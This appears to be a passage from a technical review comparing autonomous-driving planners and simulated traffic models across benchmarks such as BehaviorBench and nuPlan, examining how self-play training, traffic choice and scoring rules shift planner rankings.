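$$\text{score}=K\,D\,A\,\big(0.2\,C+0.5\,L+0.3\,M\big).$$

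$K$ is 1 if the ego vehicle causes no collision, $D$ is 1 if it stays on the road, and $A$ is 1 if it arrives. Each is otherwise 0, so any one failure reduces the score to zero. $C$, $L$ and $M$ range from 0 to 1 and measure comfort, alignment with the lane and closeness to the lane's centre. A planner that always arrives safely might therefore score 60 out of 100 if its comfort and lane-keeping are poor.

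The table gives the average scores on the interactive scenes. PDM-Closed is a hand-written planner that tries 15 variants of IDM driving at every step. The hybrid combines PDM-Closed with the simple self-play policy. The realism column shows how the traffic itself scores under Waymo's 2024 rules. On that scale, random actions score 0.41.

| Traffic | Realism | IDM planner | PDM-Closed | SMART | Self-play | Hybrid |
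|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, simple reward | 0.64 | 21 | 29 | 34 | 59 | 74 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 15 | 24 | 28 | 45 | 57 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 16 | 30 | 37 | 47 | 63 |
| Log replay | 0.80 | 12 | 21 | 38 | 37 | 52 |
| Aggressive | 0.68 | 11 | 21 | 24 | 46 | 53 |
| Normal | 0.69 | 8 | 14 | 19 | 43 | 47 |
| Cautious | 0.68 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 39 |
| Mixed styles | 0.68 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 43 | 45 |

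The self-play policy scores 59 among copies of itself, 47 among SMART cars, 45 among IDM cars and 37 among replayed cars. Among copies, one trained policy arrived in 97% of scenes and caused a collision in 0.5%. Among IDM cars, the same policy arrived in 80% and caused a collision in 4%. Among replayed cars, it caused a collision in 21%, presumably because it drove into spaces that a copy would have left free.

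*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the policy has learned the habits of its training partners too closely. Overfitting is probably a cause, but it may not account for the whole drop. The three planners without a self-play component also scored 5 to 6 points higher each among self-play cars than among IDM cars, so self-play traffic seems to be easier for planners in general. One likely reason is that self-play cars reach their destinations quickly and the simulator then removes them, which clears the road sooner. If the self-play policy benefits equally, this advantage explains 5 or 6 of the 14 points between self-play and IDM traffic, and overfitting explains the other 8 or 9.

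The realism scores do little to show which row to trust. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers all score 0.68 or 0.69 for realism, yet PDM-Closed scores 21 among the aggressive drivers and 8 among the cautious ones.

### Why more training did not close the gap

The researchers trained their self-play policies for 100 billion steps, about 317 years of driving at ten steps a second, and tested them at intervals. The policy with the simple reward caused almost no collisions in any test when it drove among copies of itself. Among IDM cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily during training. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap.

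Reinforcement learning improves a policy only in situations that come up in training. Once the copies have learned to share the road, they seldom meet a driver who, like an IDM car, stays on the lane's centre line and ignores a car alongside. Further training repeats the encounters that the copies already handle well and may make their shared habits more rigid.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* calls GIGAFLOW's remedy, varied reward weights, highly effective but demanding to train. BehaviorBench's own adjustable policy hints at what the remedy achieves at a smaller scale. On its normal setting, it caused collisions in 3.7% of interactive scenes among IDM cars, compared with 4.0% for the simple policy. The comparison is rough because the two policies also differ in their rewards and controls, but varied weights clearly did not remove the problem here. GIGAFLOW trained for about thirty times as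 long and scored 93.8 in nuPlan's IDM traffic, compared with 67 for BehaviorBench's simple self-play policy. Its training also differed in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from variety and how much from scale.

The hybrid planner is a remedy that needs fewer resources. PDM-Closed drives as long as at least one of its 15 proposals scores above zero. If all 15 score zero, because each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over. The planner then simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each, with the other cars at constant velocity, and carries out the one that scores best.

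The hybrid had the highest score in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. It caused collisions in 0.8% of scenes among IDM cars, compared with 4.0% for the self-play policy alone, and in 11.5% of scenes among replayed cars, compared with 21.2%. But its score fell 17 points from self-play traffic to IDM traffic, slightly more than the self-play policy's did, so it is just as sensitive to the traffic model.

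Some of the hybrid's advantage also comes from the scoring, because it uses the benchmark's formula to choose among the policy's actions. In the detailed breakdown for IDM traffic, it arrived slightly less often than the self-play policy (77% against 80%) but scored 11 points more because it drove more comfortably and kept to its lane better.

In the interactive scenes, the hybrid scored highest when it simulated about a second ahead, and its score declined with longer simulations. The researchers attribute this to the assumption that other cars will carry on regardless of what the ego vehicle does. Over several seconds, that assumption makes most gaps look closed.

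### Self-play with other company

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the carmaker Xiaomi, found almost no difference between self-play and simpler traffic. The team first trained a policy as the only learner on the road, with replayed cars in half of the training scenes and IDM cars in the other half. A few of the cars ahead braked without warning, at up to 10 m/s². In the self-play version, the same network also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles.

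The policy trained without self-play averaged 93.0 over six nuPlan tests, three with replayed traffic and three with IDM traffic. The best of four self-play versions averaged 93.1, and the other three averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. These scores don't isolate the effect of self-play, because the self-play versions were also trained with twice as many updates, a quarter as many simulated worlds, and slightly fewer recorded scenes.

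The Xiaomi team attributes the small benefit to nuPlan, where interacting naturally with the IDM cars brings no advantage. This may explain why self-play did not help, but not why it did no harm, when BehaviorBench's self-play policy did so badly among the same kinds of car. The most likely reason is that Xiaomi's self-play version still trained with IDM and replayed cars around it, so it had already trained with the kinds of driver used in the test, while BehaviorBench's policy had trained only with copies of itself.

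Together, the training experiments support training policies in mixed traffic. A policy does well among the kinds of driver it trained with but may do badly among others, even simpler ones. Training with a mixture of simulated drivers may still not prepare a policy for human drivers, who may differ from every driver in the mixture.

### How a hand-written planner came first

Swapping the traffic in a test raises a different problem, because nobody retrains the planners and only their scores change. The debate centres on nuPlan and on the planner that won its 2023 challenge. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the winning entry, which beat 24 others. Its driving came from PDM-Closed, which repeats these steps:

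1. Find the centre line of a sequence of lanes that leads to the destination.
2. Predict that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction.
3. Generate 15 proposals with the IDM: five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, each on the centre line and 1 m to either side.
4. Simulate each proposal for four seconds.
5. Score the results for safety, progress and comfort, and follow the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, brake hard.

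The challenge also tested how well each entry predicted the recorded human driver's path over eight seconds. PDM-Closed scores only 42 out of 100 on this test on Val14, the team's standard set of test scenes. The team therefore added a learned module that adjusts only the path beyond the first two seconds. This raised the score to 84. The driving didn't change, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds.

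On the same scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 among IDM cars and 93 among replayed cars. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73, and a plain IDM planner scored 77 and 76. PDM-Closed kept its lead among replayed cars, which suggests that familiarity with IDM traffic was not the main reason for it.

The design of the test is a better explanation. PDM-Closed's internal score closely resembles nuPlan's, and its internal simulation uses the same controller and vehicle model, so it is largely a program for maximising the nuPlan score. Most of the scenes are also easy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* argues that a car can largely solve them by following its lane and checking for collisions.

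### SMART traffic in nuPlan

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with SMART. They tested 13 planners and a replay of the recorded human driver, on the same ordinary scenes and on 280 hard ones. The hard scenes are those where PDM-Closed had done worst. Nearly all scores fell, but by amounts that depended on the kind of planner:

| Kind of planner | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes |
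|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (2 planners) | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Hand-written and learned parts (4) | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| Learned by imitation (6) | −5.2 | −2.8 |
| Learned by reinforcement (CaRL) | −3 | −3 |

The ranking of planners changed little when Hagedorn and colleagues replaced IDM traffic with SMART, although they conclude that IDM traffic distorts it. On the ordinary scenes, CaRL and PDM-Closed tied at 93 with the IDM, and CaRL led by one point with SMART. Two weak planners near the bottom also changed places. On the hard scenes, two neighbouring pairs in the middle of the list changed places, and CaRL led in both kinds of traffic. A developer would have chosen much the same planner with either traffic model.

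CaRL's result also suggests that training among IDM cars prepares a policy reasonably well for ordinary driving. CaRL trained among IDM cars and lost only 3 points among SMART cars, while BehaviorBench's self-play policy lost 12 points when it moved from copies of itself to SMART. The two benchmarks score driving differently, so the sizes of these losses aren't strictly comparable.

The differences are larger in particular kinds of scene. Ten of the 13 planners did better in lane changes among SMART cars, which, unlike IDM cars, respond to vehicles in the next lane. The plain IDM planner gained 9 points in these scenes, because in IDM traffic neither it nor the cars around it responded to vehicles in the next lane. In scenes that begin in stationary traffic, 12 of the 13 planners scored lower with SMART cars.

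The planners' ranking changed much more in lane-change scenes with extra cars. At the highest density, PlanTF, an imitation planner, scored highest among IDM cars with 74 but fell to 42 among SMART cars. CaRL fell from 66 to 29, and two other learned planners fell from 61 to 0. The plain IDM planner came first among SMART cars with 53, partly because it didn't attempt a lane change that had become nearly impossible. With only ten scenes at each density, one failure can lower a planner's score by up to 10 points, so the exact order means little, though a fall from 61 to 0 is harder to attribute to chance.

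BehaviorBench also reports a reversal, based on far more scenes. On its 1,000 random scenes of everyday traffic, PDM-Closed beats the simple self-play policy by 2 to 6 points when the other cars are IDM, SMART, replayed or simple self-play cars. When the other cars are any of the four kinds of adjustable drivers, the self-play policy wins by 2 to 5 points.

### Two learned models that disagree

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of swap with a diffusion model and got a different result. Their program scores each car near the ego vehicle by its distance and its differences in speed and heading. The diffusion model drives the cars with the highest scores, and the rest replay their recorded paths. The eight planners ranked the same as before on ordinary scenes. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed dropped from second place to fourth, and Diffusion Planner, which learns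 by imitation, rose from third to first.

Peng and colleagues see this as evidence that learned planners handle realistic interaction better than results in IDM traffic had suggested. But most of these planners lost points on the same hard scenes in SMART's traffic, which is also learned from nuPlan's recordings. The next table compares the two experiments and adds the log-replay scores listed in *DriveZero*. The IDM column comes from Peng and colleagues, and Hagedorn and colleagues' IDM figures differ from it by little more than a point.

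| Driver of the ego vehicle, hard scenes | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 69 | 64 | 86 | 86 |
| IDM planner | 62 | 55 | 57 | 56 |
| PDM-Closed | 75 | 74 | 67 | 65 |
| PlanTF | 60 | 58 | 73 | 70 |
| Diffusion Planner | 69 | 63 | 76 | 76 |

The diffusion column is almost the same as the log-replay column. For five of the six planners that appear in both papers, the two scores differ by at most 4 points, and by at most 1 point on the ordinary scenes. The exception is Urban Driver, an older imitation planner, with differences of 5 and 14 points. So the planners that gained in nuPlan-R are mostly the ones that already did well in replay.

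This would be expected if the diffusion traffic stays close to the recording, which the design encourages. Most cars are simply replayed. The model also takes a goal for each car it controls, and if those goals come from the recording, they would pull the cars back towards their recorded paths. Peng and colleagues present the traffic's similarity to the recording as a sign of realism, which it is while the ego vehicle drives much like the recorded human. Once the ego vehicle drives differently, the similarity may mean that the other drivers are not reacting enough.

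Hagedorn and colleagues report that SMART cars were on average 0.75 m from their recorded positions over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 m for IDM cars. But on the ordinary scenes, a replay of the human driver scores 76 among SMART cars, lower than the 80 it scores among IDM cars and the 94 it scores among replayed cars. If SMART cars stayed that close to the recording throughout a test, the replay should score about as well among them as among replayed cars. The tests run for 15 seconds, so SMART cars may drift much further from the recording than the eight-second figure suggests.

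### Scores tied to the recorded driver

Some of these shifts come from the scoring rather than from how well a planner deals with other drivers. nuPlan measures a planner's progress along the recorded driver's route and compares it with how far that driver got. Log replay opens gaps in traffic at the same moments when the recorded driver used them, which suits a planner that imitates human drivers. If the simulated cars set off more slowly than the real ones did, the ego vehicle falls behind the recorded driver however well it drives.

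Hagedorn and colleagues' breakdown fits this account. Progress fell for 11 of the 13 planners when SMART replaced the IDM. PDM-Closed's progress score fell by 2.8 points and its collision score by only 0.3. They attribute the lower scores to the loss of the IDM's passive traffic, which leaves large gaps and yields early. They may well be right, but the progress score cannot show whether a planner negotiates badly or the traffic is moving more slowly than it did in the recording.

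The replayed human driver shows that changing the traffic model can lower a score by 20 points even when the ego vehicle drives the same way. This driver completed every scene safely in real traffic and takes the same path in every test. Yet its score on the hard scenes ranges from 64 to 86 depending on the traffic model, a wider range than for any planner in the table. Because a replayed driver cannot adapt to traffic as a planner can, its losses are an imperfect guide to a planner's.

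BehaviorBench depends more heavily on the recording, because a planner that doesn't reach its destination before the scene ends scores zero. Among cautious cars, PDM-Closed arrived in 9% of the interactive scenes, caused a collision in 7% and left the road in 3%. In the remaining 81%, it mostly seems to have been stuck behind someone, which counts the same as a crash. PDM-Closed also cannot change lanes, and the selection favored scenes where the ego vehicle had to turn or change lanes. Its low scores show that it often failed to arrive, but they are weak evidence of whether it is dangerous.

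The nuPlan score is also incomplete because it does not count red-light violations. When the Xiaomi team added a penalty for them in a separate experiment, violations fell from 3.9% to 2.0% in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, so the policy that ran more red lights scored higher.

A fairer comparison would score safety and progress separately and measure progress against what was possible in the simulated traffic. That requires estimating how far a good driver could have got among those cars, which is harder than calculating the distance driven in a recording.

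### No people in the traffic

PlanTF gains 13 points on the hard scenes when diffusion traffic replaces the IDM, but loses about a point when SMART replaces it. More testing with the same models cannot show which change is closer to what would happen among human drivers, because all the drivers in these tests are simulated or replayed. Even if the traffic models agreed, the result could still be wrong, because models trained on the same recordings can share the same mistakes.

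Even a model with perfect probabilities can produce the wrong ranking of planners if the simulator always picks the most likely action. Hagedorn and colleagues had SMART's cars take the most likely token at every step to make their tests repeatable. Suppose that in the merge from earlier sections, 60% of real drivers behind would make room and 40% would close the gap. In such a simulator, every driver behind would make room. With the invented rewards used earlier, a planner that always moves over would score 1 in the test, and a planner that always waits would score 0.5. On the road, moving over would earn only 0.2 on average, so the planner that scored higher in the test would be the worse choice. Drawing each response at random according to its probability would fix this fault, but each test would then need many runs.

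Xiaomi has run a policy from these experiments in real traffic with a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city street. The company trained this policy on its own recordings with self-play switched on, because it expects simulated cars driven by the policy to react more naturally than replayed or rule-based ones. *DriveZero* gives no collision or intervention rates for the real-world drives and no comparison with a policy trained without self-play, so it is still unknown whether the choice of training traffic affected the people driving around these cars.
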